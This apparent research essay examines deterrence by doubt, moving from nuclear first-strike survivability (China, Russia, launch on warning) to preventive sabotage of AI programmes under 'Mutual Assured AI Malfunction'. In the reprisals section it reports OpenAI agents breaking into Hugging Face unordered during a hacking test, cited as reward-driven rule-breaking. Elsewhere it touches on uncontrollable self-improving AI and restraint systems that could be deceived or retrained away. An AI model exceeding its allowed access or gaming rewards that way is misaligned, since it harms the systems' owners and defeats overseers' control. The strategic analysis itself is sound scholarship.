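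The figure also covers only 20 silos and does not describe China's present force. It leaves out mobile missiles, submarines, any silo missing from the target list and a warhead smuggled in by boat. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that China is developing three new fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles and building more silos for its older liquid-fuel ones. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the total at 350 new silos by the 2030s. An attacker with a 99.7% chance of destroying each of 350 silos would have only about a 35% chance of destroying them all, and would use 1,050 warheads at three per silo.

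### Outside the silos

Lieber and Press also modelled an attack on Russia and concluded that the United States had a good chance of destroying every long-range weapon. Blair and Chen accepted their figures for the sizes of the two arsenals but objected to their assumptions about what each side would be doing when the attack began.

In the model, the United States secretly prepares nearly its whole nuclear force. But the weapons for American bombers are normally kept in storage. Arming the first bombers would take at least 12 hours, and readying most of the force would take 72. The United States would also have to prepare crews, tanker aircraft and communications. Blair and Chen thought Russia could hardly miss these preparations, especially in a crisis that would make an American president consider attacking.

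Lieber and Press also assumed either that all 291 of Russia's SS-25 mobile missiles would be in their 40 garrisons, or that the nine or so outside would be visible to satellites. Blair and Chen answered that one or two regiments were usually in the field, and sometimes three. Their sources were unnamed experts with access to intelligence, so outsiders cannot check this. They accepted that satellites might sometimes spot a launcher, but nobody had shown how often, or for how long. Russian submarines made only three patrols in 2005, yet Blair and Chen saw no good evidence that the United States could be sure of sinking any boat at sea. They raised the estimated number of surviving mobile weapons from zero to between a handful and several tens.

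This is a strong reply to the claim that a strike would leave no surviving weapons. It is less reassuring about what leaders would do, since Blair and Chen conceded that a president might reasonably consider attacking if a Russian strike seemed imminent and unavoidable.

They also conceded that an attacker had one plausible way to prevent any retaliation, by destroying the Russian command system before anyone could send an order. If the attack succeeded, Russia could be left with no usable weapons, however many were intact. Blair reported elsewhere that secret Soviet computer simulations had produced the same result. This is the most serious technical threat to existential deterrence, because an attacker may not need to find every missile. But the attacker would have to be sure that no local commander could fire without orders, and could not learn that by counting missiles from space.

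American planners did not expect to destroy everything. According to Blair and Chen, during the Cold War they had to be able to destroy 70 to 90% of each class of Soviet targets. As late as 1991 they assigned 69 warheads to a single radar near Moscow, because it was hard to destroy and was protected by interceptors. In 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but held back, partly because they had only sketchy information about where its facilities were.

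Blair and Chen's historical argument is weaker. They wrote that Russia's forces had become just as vulnerable in the early 1990s, and that no nuclear crisis or arms race had followed. But the United States had no reason to attack Russia in those years, so the peace does not show that doubt about a few surviving missiles would restrain a government in a serious dispute.

### How uncertain is enough?

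China is the best case for studying deterrence by doubt because for decades its nuclear deterrent relied almost entirely on an attacker's doubt that a first strike would destroy every weapon. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, replaced the Cold War question "how much is enough?" with "how uncertain is enough?" He rejected both Lieber and Press's assumption of nearly perfect American intelligence and the opposite view that any uncertainty is enough to deter.

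Wu, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, defined assured retaliation as the ability to strike back even after a surprise attack in peacetime. A country could achieve it by building a very large arsenal, keeping at least one very quiet submarine at sea, launching silo-based missiles on warning, or keeping mobile missiles constantly moving along random routes. China did none of these things in 2013. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and it normally stored its warheads apart from its missiles and kept its mobile missiles in garrison.

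Instead, China relied on hiding them. Deng Xiaoping spoke in 1978 of using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war. According to Wu's reconstruction from Chinese press reports, crews keep the missiles underground in peacetime. If an attack seems likely, they either disperse the missiles to camouflaged sites or wait out the attack in the tunnels and then roll the missiles out to fire. Crews moving launchers stop and cover them when a foreign satellite is due overhead. This approach has fairly obvious weaknesses. A unit of DF-21 missiles travels with six service trucks, which makes it easier to spot. Crews can fire only from sites surveyed in advance. An attacker could also trap the missiles by blocking the tunnel entrances.

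Wu then asked when other governments began to take this force seriously. China tested a bomb in 1964 and dropped one from an aircraft in 1965. Its H-6 bomber could in theory reach Moscow on a one-way flight, so there was already a very small chance of retaliation. Wu argues that the Soviet nuclear threats of 1969 show this chance was too small to deter. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin to believe that China could retaliate until the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the mobile DF-3 missile. Chinese leaders themselves were not confident of this until the mid-1980s.

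The ten-year gap between foreign and Chinese confidence supports part of Bundy's case. Foreign analysts tended to assume that a missile would work once China had deployed it, while Chinese leaders knew that their missile troops could not yet launch on their own. A potential attacker may therefore have more confidence in a small force than its owner does, and Wu thinks this makes both sides more careful. But he dated the threshold by when governments believed China could retaliate, which doesn't show that this belief stopped them from attacking.

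In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in each case, and concluded that China's own standard for effective deterrence is very low.

That conclusion is about what satisfied Beijing, which may not be what deterred Moscow or Washington. Chinese leaders also had other reasons for accepting a vulnerable force. Wu says they put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability, and Blair and Chen add that China lacked the money to compete with the superpowers. Still, the Chinese government had more at stake than any theorist, and for decades it accepted a risk that American planners would have thought intolerable.

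### Finding mobile missiles

People who think mobile missiles would survive an attack often cite the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and its allies carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed any mobile launchers. Wu warns against expecting the same result in China, because American intelligence watches China's nuclear forces far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's Scuds. Boyd notes three advances since 1991: stealthy drones that can circle for long periods, better methods for locating radio signals, and networks of ground sensors.

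CSIS considers Israel's campaign in June 2025 a closer comparison. After years of intelligence work that included smuggling attack drones into Iran, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the Iranian force. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in the next ones. Israel says it prevented a planned barrage of 1,000.

The campaign was a great success against conventional missiles, but it would have been a catastrophe if the missiles had been nuclear, because two-thirds of the launchers survived and Iran kept firing. It shows that a well-prepared attacker can now find many mobile launchers, but not that it can find all of them.

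Artificial intelligence could help mainly by shortening the time between seeing a launcher and hitting it. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. Analysts need 30 minutes to recognize it, and a missile fired from a submarine needs another 15 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 36 warheads. If software recognizes the launcher immediately, the circle shrinks to a radius of ten kilometres, and seven warheads can cover it. (Rough terrain and a limited number of roads would reduce both figures.)

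That large improvement could make a hopeless barrage feasible. However, software cannot shorten the missile's flight. An armed drone already overhead could strike much sooner, but CSIS points out that the United States could not count on controlling the air over China.

Recognizing every launcher is harder than recognizing most of them. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 other large vehicles, and the software identifies 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will find about 95 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it identifies all 100 launchers is only 0.6%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would increase that chance to about 90%, so better software could in principle remove most of this doubt. Combining photographs with radar and intercepted signals would also help, because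 a launcher that looks like an ordinary truck may emit different radio signals.

A defender can use decoys to create false alarms and use up the attacker's warheads, or disperse its weapons so that the attacker has more places to search. Tunnels and camouflage prevent sensors from recording anything for the software to analyse. Jamming a radar satellite or sending it false radio signals can make its data useless, although jamming may also show the attacker where to look. In 2006, Blair and Chen thought that hiding weapons was still easier than finding them, and that simple countermeasures could offset new American sensors.

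An attacker also has trouble knowing how many launchers its search has missed, because it can count only the ones it has found. A spy or a factory's production figures might reveal the total. Under arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the numbers and locations of their weapons. China has refused to share such information because it thinks that revealing where its silos are would weaken deterrence.

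CSIS used Wu's 2020 model to estimate what would survive an American attack on China's present force and on the one it may have in 2035. Today, probably no silo-based missile would survive. Even if China filled its new silos with missiles that already carried warheads, no more than two or three would survive on average. Few mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime. If China's force were on high alert in the 2030s and American sensors were still improving, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total.

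CSIS presents this as a serious weakness, which it is by the standard of assured destruction, but much less so by Bundy's. If an average of two or three silo-based missiles survive, and each missile's survival is independent of the others', the chance that at least one survives is roughly 86 to 95%. Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate many American cities. An attacker might hope to shoot them down, and CSIS notes that supporters of missile defence want future systems to handle attacks of about this size. But if a defence had a 90% chance of stopping each of 30 warheads independently, it would have only about a 4% chance of stopping them all.

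The peacetime case is more worrying because the doubt about surviving weapons depends on China receiving enough warning to disperse its missiles. CSIS still considers a disarming strike very difficult, because the United States would have to hold back perhaps half of its deployed warheads to deter Russia, and its conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China.

Submarines are a separate problem for the attacker because satellite photographs cannot show a boat deep under water. Software may pick out a faint engine noise that a human listener would miss, but only if the sound reaches a sensor. China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol at all times. CSIS expects that in a crisis, American and allied forces would confine these boats to protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. It attributes this to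 the boats' noise, about a hundred times that of American and Russian submarines, rather than to a new way of finding quiet ones. A navy with a single boat at sea also risks losing every missile it has at sea to one collision or one successful hunt.

### The price of keeping doubt alive

A government that fears losing its missiles can fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive, a policy known as launch on warning and sometimes called launch under attack. Land-based missiles take 25 to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, so radars and satellites can detect them in time for a very quick reply. According to Blair and Chen, both superpowers acquired this option in the 1970s and 1980s and came to prefer it to retaliating only after an attack.

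Launch on warning (LOW) can create doubt even when it would probably fail. In 1992 the United States began to deploy submarine missiles that were accurate enough to destroy silos and could arrive before Russia had time to launch. But Blair and Chen estimated that the missiles would beat a Russian launch by only a few seconds to a few minutes, and no careful planner would risk a country on so small a margin. Blair and Chen called this "Existential LOW".

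The drawback is that leaders have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real, choose a response and send the order. Blair and Chen describe the result as a prepared script in which officials work through checklists. If a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years, and there is a 1% chance that leaders respond to it by launching, the risk of accidental war is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years.

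Launch on warning strengthens deterrence only if the existing chance of retaliation was too low. If a potential attacker's break-even chance is 1%, raising the chance of retaliation from 40% to 80% adds no deterrence. Someone who believes that a slight chance is enough should therefore regard launch on warning as a needless danger. China's long refusal to adopt it fits that belief better than American or Russian practice does.

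China may be moving toward launching its missiles before an attack can destroy them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China’s Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015) found signs in Chinese military writing of pressure to adopt launch on warning. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described growing Chinese interest in launching under attack. The new silos give China more reason to launch early, because they are easy to find and CSIS expects almost none of their missiles to survive if China waits. But China has only three early-warning satellites in orbit, so it would have little chance to check whether an alarm was real.

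Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States should keep and improve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack by destroying Chinese weapons first. Chinese experts had wanted a plain answer to the question "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" and distrusted the reply they got. An American force that could destroy most of China's weapons might save many American lives in a war, even though it could not remove the doubt about whether the rest would survive. It also gives China a reason to make those remaining weapons quicker to launch.

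Delegating authority to local commanders also preserves the attacker's doubt, but it has a similar drawback. Wohlstetter warned that weapons relying on decentralized control to survive carry a greater risk of accidents, which is why he made safe peacetime operation the first of his hurdles. He also noted that a bomber crew can take off on an alarm and turn back if no further order comes, but nobody can reliably recall a missile. Schelling (1960) complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

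A safer course is to send submarines to sea and mobile missiles into the field when a crisis begins. The Soviet Union planned to do this, and normally kept only 15 to 25% of its missile submarines on patrol. Dispersal is dangerous while it is under way, because it may look like preparation for an attack and gives the enemy a reason to strike before the weapons are out of reach. Lieber and Press considered such steps destabilizing. Blair and Chen replied that the crisis becomes somewhat safer once the weapons have dispersed, because the enemy can no longer hope to destroy them and their owner no longer has to fire them at the first alarm.

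## What could survive an attack on an AI programme, and what reprisals could follow?

Writers on AI policy have begun to apply Cold War ideas about deterrence to the competition between the United States and China. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A government that expected a rival to build it first might attack the rival's AI programme, as Kaysen considered attacking Soviet bombers and missiles while there were few of them. Whether doubt would deter such a government depends on what would survive the attack and how else the victim could retaliate.

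### Why attack an AI project?

The best-known proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predicted that rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

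Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. It might even escape nuclear retaliation, for example by building an effective missile defence. It could promise to use its AI peacefully, but Russia, say, would have no reason to believe such a promise from the United States. Other powerful states, they conclude, would therefore see the project as a threat to their existence.

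A short lead matters more if AI research speeds up. Hendrycks and Khoja are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. If American research then became ten times faster, the United States would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate in the six months it took China to reach the same point. A recursion might also produce AI that nobody could control, which would give even the leader's allies a reason to want it stopped.

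A lead like this may not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a state may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people across all kinds of mental work.) Staying that far ahead would be hard if each advance took more resources than the last and rivals could copy or steal the results. But a government may attack because it fears a rival's dominance, even if that fear is unjustified.

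Governments may also be slow to become afraid. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

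### From spying to strikes

MAIM is a ladder of increasingly severe steps. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building, and may then sabotage the project covertly. If that is not enough, it can move to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. The final danger is a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to explain this ladder to each other in advance. The early steps would serve partly as warnings, and a rival that ignored them would reveal how determined it was.

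To keep the arrangement stable, the proposal also says that states should discuss which projects they would not tolerate, with an intelligence recursion as the clearest example. They should avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Eventually, inspections and technical checks on the location of AI chips could replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal version could work without treaties, because states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other.

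Despite its name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because its main threat is that the project will fail, which makes it closer to denial than to punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja write that it "doesn't depend on retaliation". A state attacks the project because it sees the project as a threat, and they compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A government may hold back just because it expects somebody to sabotage its work, so the saboteur need not reveal itself.

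This changes how large the chance of a response must be. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If the only danger is that sabotage will make it fail, the project is worth starting unless the sabotage is more than 99% likely to work. Under the earlier formula for retaliation, a 1% chance is enough to deter if the loss is 99 times the gain. A small chance of losing a city can outweigh a large prize in a way that a small chance of losing a data centre usually cannot. Sabotage could still slow a project and make it more expensive, even if it did not deter the government from starting.

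### Two acts to deter

A state might want to deter two different acts, which are easy to confuse because MAIM uses the threat of one to prevent the other.

| Act | Who might do it | Why | What they would have to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on an AI programme | Most likely a state that is falling behind | It fears that the leader will dominate it | The victim's surviving AI, and reprisals of other kinds |
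| A bid for dominance | The leader | It wants a lasting advantage, or fears that a rival will get there first | Sabotage of the project, and any weapons its rivals could still use |

The attacker could also be the leading state, which might strike the project in second place if its lead is narrow. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, that loses hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models and prefers outright war.

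Measures that deter sabotage can encourage a bid for dominance. If Washington convinced Beijing that it would answer sabotage with massive force, American data centres would be safer, but China would lose a way to stop an American bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney describe a possible American strategy of threatening massive retaliation, hardening AI projects and making it difficult for China to know how advanced they are. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreement on what would trigger an attack.

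*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. "Riding out" an attack is a Cold War term for absorbing it before replying. An attacker has less to gain from striking a resilient industry. But Hendrycks and his colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because a project that nobody can stop would alarm everyone else.

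If a state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals' surviving AI matters less than whether their other weapons still work. Tan assumes they would not. In Tan's model, a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives because the threat of a second strike restrains its enemy, but a state that loses the race to AGI has no credible second strike. But Wildeford and Delaney think rivals could probably protect their nuclear forces against AI-assisted attack, and Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome simple countermeasures.

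The leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to show that it would not use advanced AI to strike first. The United States could build military AI that refuses to take part in a first strike, but the system would have to judge correctly what counts as one, and an operator might deceive it. A system that works only inside a certain area is easier to build, because it needs to know only where it is. The United States could also arrange for important assets to shut down, for example by cutting the power to military data centres, if credible evidence shows that it struck first. It might get round this by training new AI without the restriction, so the scheme would need a way to detect that too.

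### The strikes on Amazon

No state is known to have destroyed a leading AI project. The closest case so far is Iran's attack on data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed nearby and damaged a third site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. According to Kahn (2026), the attacks disrupted services including banking and payments.

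AWS divides each region into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. The backup system relied on the zones failing independently, but the war made them fail together, just as an attack on a few airfields can destroy a large force of bombers.

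By September, AWS had given up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). But most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups if they had them. Repairs were much slower than copying data. Six months after the first strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

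The case shows that a few drones can put large data centres out of action for months, and that the data in them survives if somebody has a copy in another country. It is less useful for judging how well a leading AI project would survive an attack, because these were regional commercial sites and Iran was not trying to find and destroy every copy of the data. A government that expected an attack on its most important AI project would presumably prepare better than the average AWS customer, but its enemy would also search harder for copies.

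### AI that might survive

The table gives rough estimates of what an AI power could still use after an attack on its main data centres. The estimates assume an attack on the AI programme alone, not on the country's armed forces.

| What is left | Chance of surviving | How soon it could act | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | High | As soon as enough chips are available | Depends on the model and the number of chips |
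| Spare or hidden computing power | Uncertain | Hours or days | Depends on how much is left |
| Staff and methods | High | Months or years | Little at first |
| Models already in use | Moderate to high | At once | Mostly by helping other forces |
| Unreleased models | Uncertain | Hours or days, with enough chips | Unknown to the attacker |
| Cyberattack | High | Hours if prepared, otherwise months | Serious disruption |
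| Strikes on data centres or chip factories | High | Hours or days | Large economic losses |
| Economic measures | Very high | Days to announce, months to take effect | Large but bearable |
| Nuclear weapons | High | About half an hour | Catastrophic |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Destroying every copy would therefore be very hard, unless the owner had kept them all in one place for fear of theft.

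Suppose a country spreads its computing power equally over 20 sites, with a copy of the weights at each, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each site. If the sites fail independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one copy survives, but on average only a tenth of the computing power is left. A research project that would have taken the full system three months would take 30 months, if its speed depended only on computing power. Unlike a surviving warhead, which can destroy a city, a single surviving copy of the weights may not be able to do much until its owner finds more chips.

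Stolen copies of a model can also survive an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that, at current levels of security, AI companies cannot prevent theft by a determined state. On a widely used scale of five security levels, most observers place the companies at two or three, and only level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. Reaching even level four would take much longer than a few months. A state that had stolen its rival's model would have less reason to attack, because it would no longer be so far behind. It would also know more about what its rival could still do after an attack.

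Whether spare computing power would survive depends on how well a country can scatter or hide it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military project might manage it, or might spread its work over many smaller sites. The UAE was considering underground data centres in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Ordinary commercial data centres could also serve as a reserve, since a government at war could take them over. An attacker would have to worry about all of these, but a few thousand chips hidden underground would not replace the computing power of a whole industry.

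People and methods are harder to destroy than buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular site, so sabotage would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. If researchers learn to train leading models on scattered computers, giant data centres may eventually become unnecessary. But an attacker can also target staff, as Israel did in June 2025 when it killed Iranian nuclear scientists as well as bombing nuclear sites. The victim could turn surviving knowledge into a threat again, like the plutonium in Boyd's argument about China, but only after months or years of work.

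Models already in use could help the attacked country retaliate immediately. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American armed forces run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on AWS, and that they did not say whether the Iranian strikes had affected it. If military users have copies in several places, they would keep the model even if an attack destroyed the laboratory that made it. But these models would mostly make existing forces faster or better informed. The attacker will already have seen roughly what they can do, and may have models nearly as good.

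Unreleased models create more doubt. AI companies normally test new models for some time before selling them, so a rival that knows only the public ones will underestimate what the company has. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Like Egypt guessing at the size of Israel's arsenal in Waltz's example, the attacker cannot be sure what even one hidden model would do. However, a secret model can deter only if the attacker suspects that it exists, and an attacker that suspects too much may instead conclude that the bid for dominance has begun.

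### Reprisals without surviving AI

A country whose AI programme was destroyed would still have its hackers, armed forces and economic power. Iran had no AI programme comparable to America's, yet it hit Amazon's data centres within about a day of the start of the American and Israeli campaign.

The victim could reply quickly with a cyberattack if it had already broken into its enemy's networks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military cyber commands routinely prepare such attacks. AI is also making some hacking easier. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI breaking rules to earn a reward. Nobody had ordered that attack, and it is little evidence of whether a government could disable a country's power grid on demand. The effects of a cyberattack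 are hard to predict, and defenders may repair the damage in days. An attacker might also hope to avoid a reply by concealing its identity. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make it easier to imitate another country's hackers.

The victim could reply in kind by striking the attacker's own data centres. This would hurt most if the attacker had a large AI industry, so the United States would have more to lose from such an exchange than a state with little AI. Iran continued its campaign after March. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran said in July it had hit the hub with cruise missiles. But Iran was already under attack, so its strikes added less risk than they would have for a state at peace.

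Chip factories are a more concentrated target. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Cutting off the supply would do lasting harm, but slowly, because the enemy's existing chips would keep working. It would also hurt almost everyone else, including the country that ordered it if that country needed the same factories. Neutral countries might side with the original attacker if this were the reprisal for an attack on one AI project.

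Governments would be more willing to order economic reprisals than any other kind. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China restricted exports of several rare earth metals in April 2025 during a dispute over tariffs. Neither step led to war, so a threat to answer sabotage with similar measures would be believable. But a government considering sabotage would probably accept the economic damage if it thought its survival was at stake.

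Nuclear weapons would survive an attack on data centres, because the attack would not be aimed at them, but it is uncertain whether anyone would order their use. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. It is unclear whether the loss of a private company's data centre would qualify, especially if nobody had died. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that American generals have made similar statements about attacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. The vague threat may have helped deter such an attack, though rivals have had little reason to attempt one in peacetime.

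A government could also raise the risk of nuclear war without deciding to start one, by putting its forces on alert or by striking back with conventional weapons and letting the fighting escalate. The attacker would then face the kind of threat Schelling described, in which neither side is sure of keeping control. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The leaders would fear both, however, and the more certain they were that an American bid for dominance would succeed, the greater the risk of nuclear war they might accept to stop it.

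## Could doubt about a rival's AI or its reprisals deter?

A government that attacks a rival's AI programme cannot be sure how the rival will respond. Bundy and Waltz thought that this kind of doubt could prevent a nuclear attack, but their argument relied on five conditions that they could mostly take for granted:

1. The attacker knows that even one surviving weapon would do vast harm.
2. No attack can reduce the chance of retaliation to zero.
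3. The attacker knows that the weapons exist.
4. Retaliation follows an attack, so a state that holds back avoids it.
5. The attacker can live with the results of waiting.

Two nuclear powers usually meet all five conditions in quiet times. In a crisis, waiting may become intolerable, which is why the frightened leader in the earlier calculation would accept a 21% chance of retaliation instead of 1%.

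### Surviving AI

Copies of a leading model would probably survive an attack, but the harm they could do is much less certain. Nobody has yet seen what a superhuman model could do to a country, so the attacker has no known minimum loss to weigh against its gain.

The attacker may also not know what AI its rival has. Seismometers can pick up a nuclear test thousands of miles away, but a company can train and test a model without any outsider noticing. But the attacker can study the models that companies sell and prepare for them.

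The biggest difference from nuclear deterrence is that a state doesn't become safe by leaving a rival's AI project alone, because the project keeps advancing, whereas a missile left in its silo does no harm. The same research could make the rival's reprisals more dangerous now and make the rival dominant later. Wildeford and Delaney point out that established nuclear powers tolerate each other's weapons and would retaliate only if someone launched them. Under MAIM, building the system is enough to provoke an attack. A leading AI project is therefore more like a country's first bomb programme than a finished arsenal, and governments have attacked bomb programmes, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025.

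### The other reprisals

The table applies the first four conditions to surviving AI and to the victim's other possible responses. The fifth, that waiting is tolerable, depends on what the attacker expects its rival to do with its AI.

| Reprisal | Is the harm known and vast? | Could the attacker rule it out? | Does the attacker know the means exist? | Does holding back avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
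| Surviving AI | No | No, though it might do little | Partly | No |
| Cyberattack | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Strikes on data centres or chip factories | Known and large | No | Yes | Yes |
| Economic measures | Known but bearable | No | Yes | Only partly |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Cyberattacks are hard to use as a threat because a government that reveals it has broken into its enemy's power grid will probably lose its access. Economic measures are a weaker threat once they have been imposed. The United States restricted chip exports to China without waiting for an attack, so China has already suffered part of the punishment and would not escape it by holding back.

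In the table, strikes on data centres and chip factories come closest to nuclear weapons. They would follow an attack, and Iran's strikes on Amazon showed that they are possible. But the losses would be mainly economic, and a government might accept them to avoid being dominated. Only nuclear weapons meet all four conditions, and they do so regardless of how much AI the victim has left, though the victim may be unlikely to use them over the loss of a data centre.

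### When waiting costs more than reprisal

Suppose a government is considering sabotaging a rival's AI project. Setting the rival back is worth 1. If the rival responds with cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, the government ends up 9 worse off. If it waits, there is a 10% chance that the rival will reach superintelligence first and dominate it, a loss of 100. (All these numbers are illustrative, and for now the example assumes that sabotage would work.)

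Waiting has an expected value of −10. In the earlier formula for a frightened leader, waiting risked a loss as bad as retaliation. Here the two losses differ, so the break-even chance of reprisal is (G + qW)/(G + L), where W is the loss from the rival's dominance and q is the chance of it. This gives (1 + 10)/(1 + 9), or 110%, so even a certain reprisal would not deter this government, because it would lose 9 by attacking, less than the 10 it can expect to lose by waiting.

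| Chance of the rival's dominance if the government waits | Break-even chance of an ordinary reprisal (costs 9) | Break-even chance of a nuclear reprisal (costs 999) | The same, if dominance is as bad as a nuclear reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 110% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 210% | 2.1% | 20.1% |

Doubt about the rival's AI can make an attack more likely, because it affects the danger of waiting as well as the danger of attacking. Suppose the government at first sees a 2% chance that the rival will become dominant and a 50% chance of an ordinary reprisal. The break-even chance of reprisal is 30%, so it holds back. Then its spies hear of a powerful unreleased model, and it raises its estimates to 8% for dominance and 70% for reprisal. The break-even chance rises to 90%, so the government attacks. In this example, each extra percentage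 point in the chance of dominance offsets ten extra points in the chance of reprisal.

The government has less reason to attack if sabotage may fail. If sabotage has only an even chance of preventing the rival's dominance, it saves an expected 5 instead of 10, and the break-even chance of reprisal falls from 110% to 60%. A likely reprisal could then deter the attack.

The possibility of a nuclear reprisal also restores deterrence. With a 10% chance of dominance, the government should hold back if it thinks the chance of a nuclear reprisal is above 1.1%. Ordinary reprisals can lower this threshold. If the government is sure to lose 9 to them, attacking is better than waiting by only 1, and a 0.1% chance of a nuclear reprisal cancels that advantage. However, nuclear weapons provide most of the deterrence here, and they would deter just as well if no copy of the victim's models survived.

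This deterrence weakens if the government thinks domination would be as bad as a nuclear reprisal. It would then accept about a 10% chance of nuclear reprisal to avoid a 10% chance of domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* allows that some adversaries would consider the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking to keep their sovereignty.

A government can also choose a form of attack that is unlikely to provoke nuclear retaliation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney lists steps China might take against American AI, from cyberattacks through hired saboteurs, assassinations and conventional missiles to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Nuclear weapons should therefore deter missile strikes on data centres better than they deter hacking.

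### A disaster that both sides share

A race to superintelligence might also end in an AI that nobody can control. In Tan's model, the size of such a shared disaster has no effect on whether the rivals hold back.

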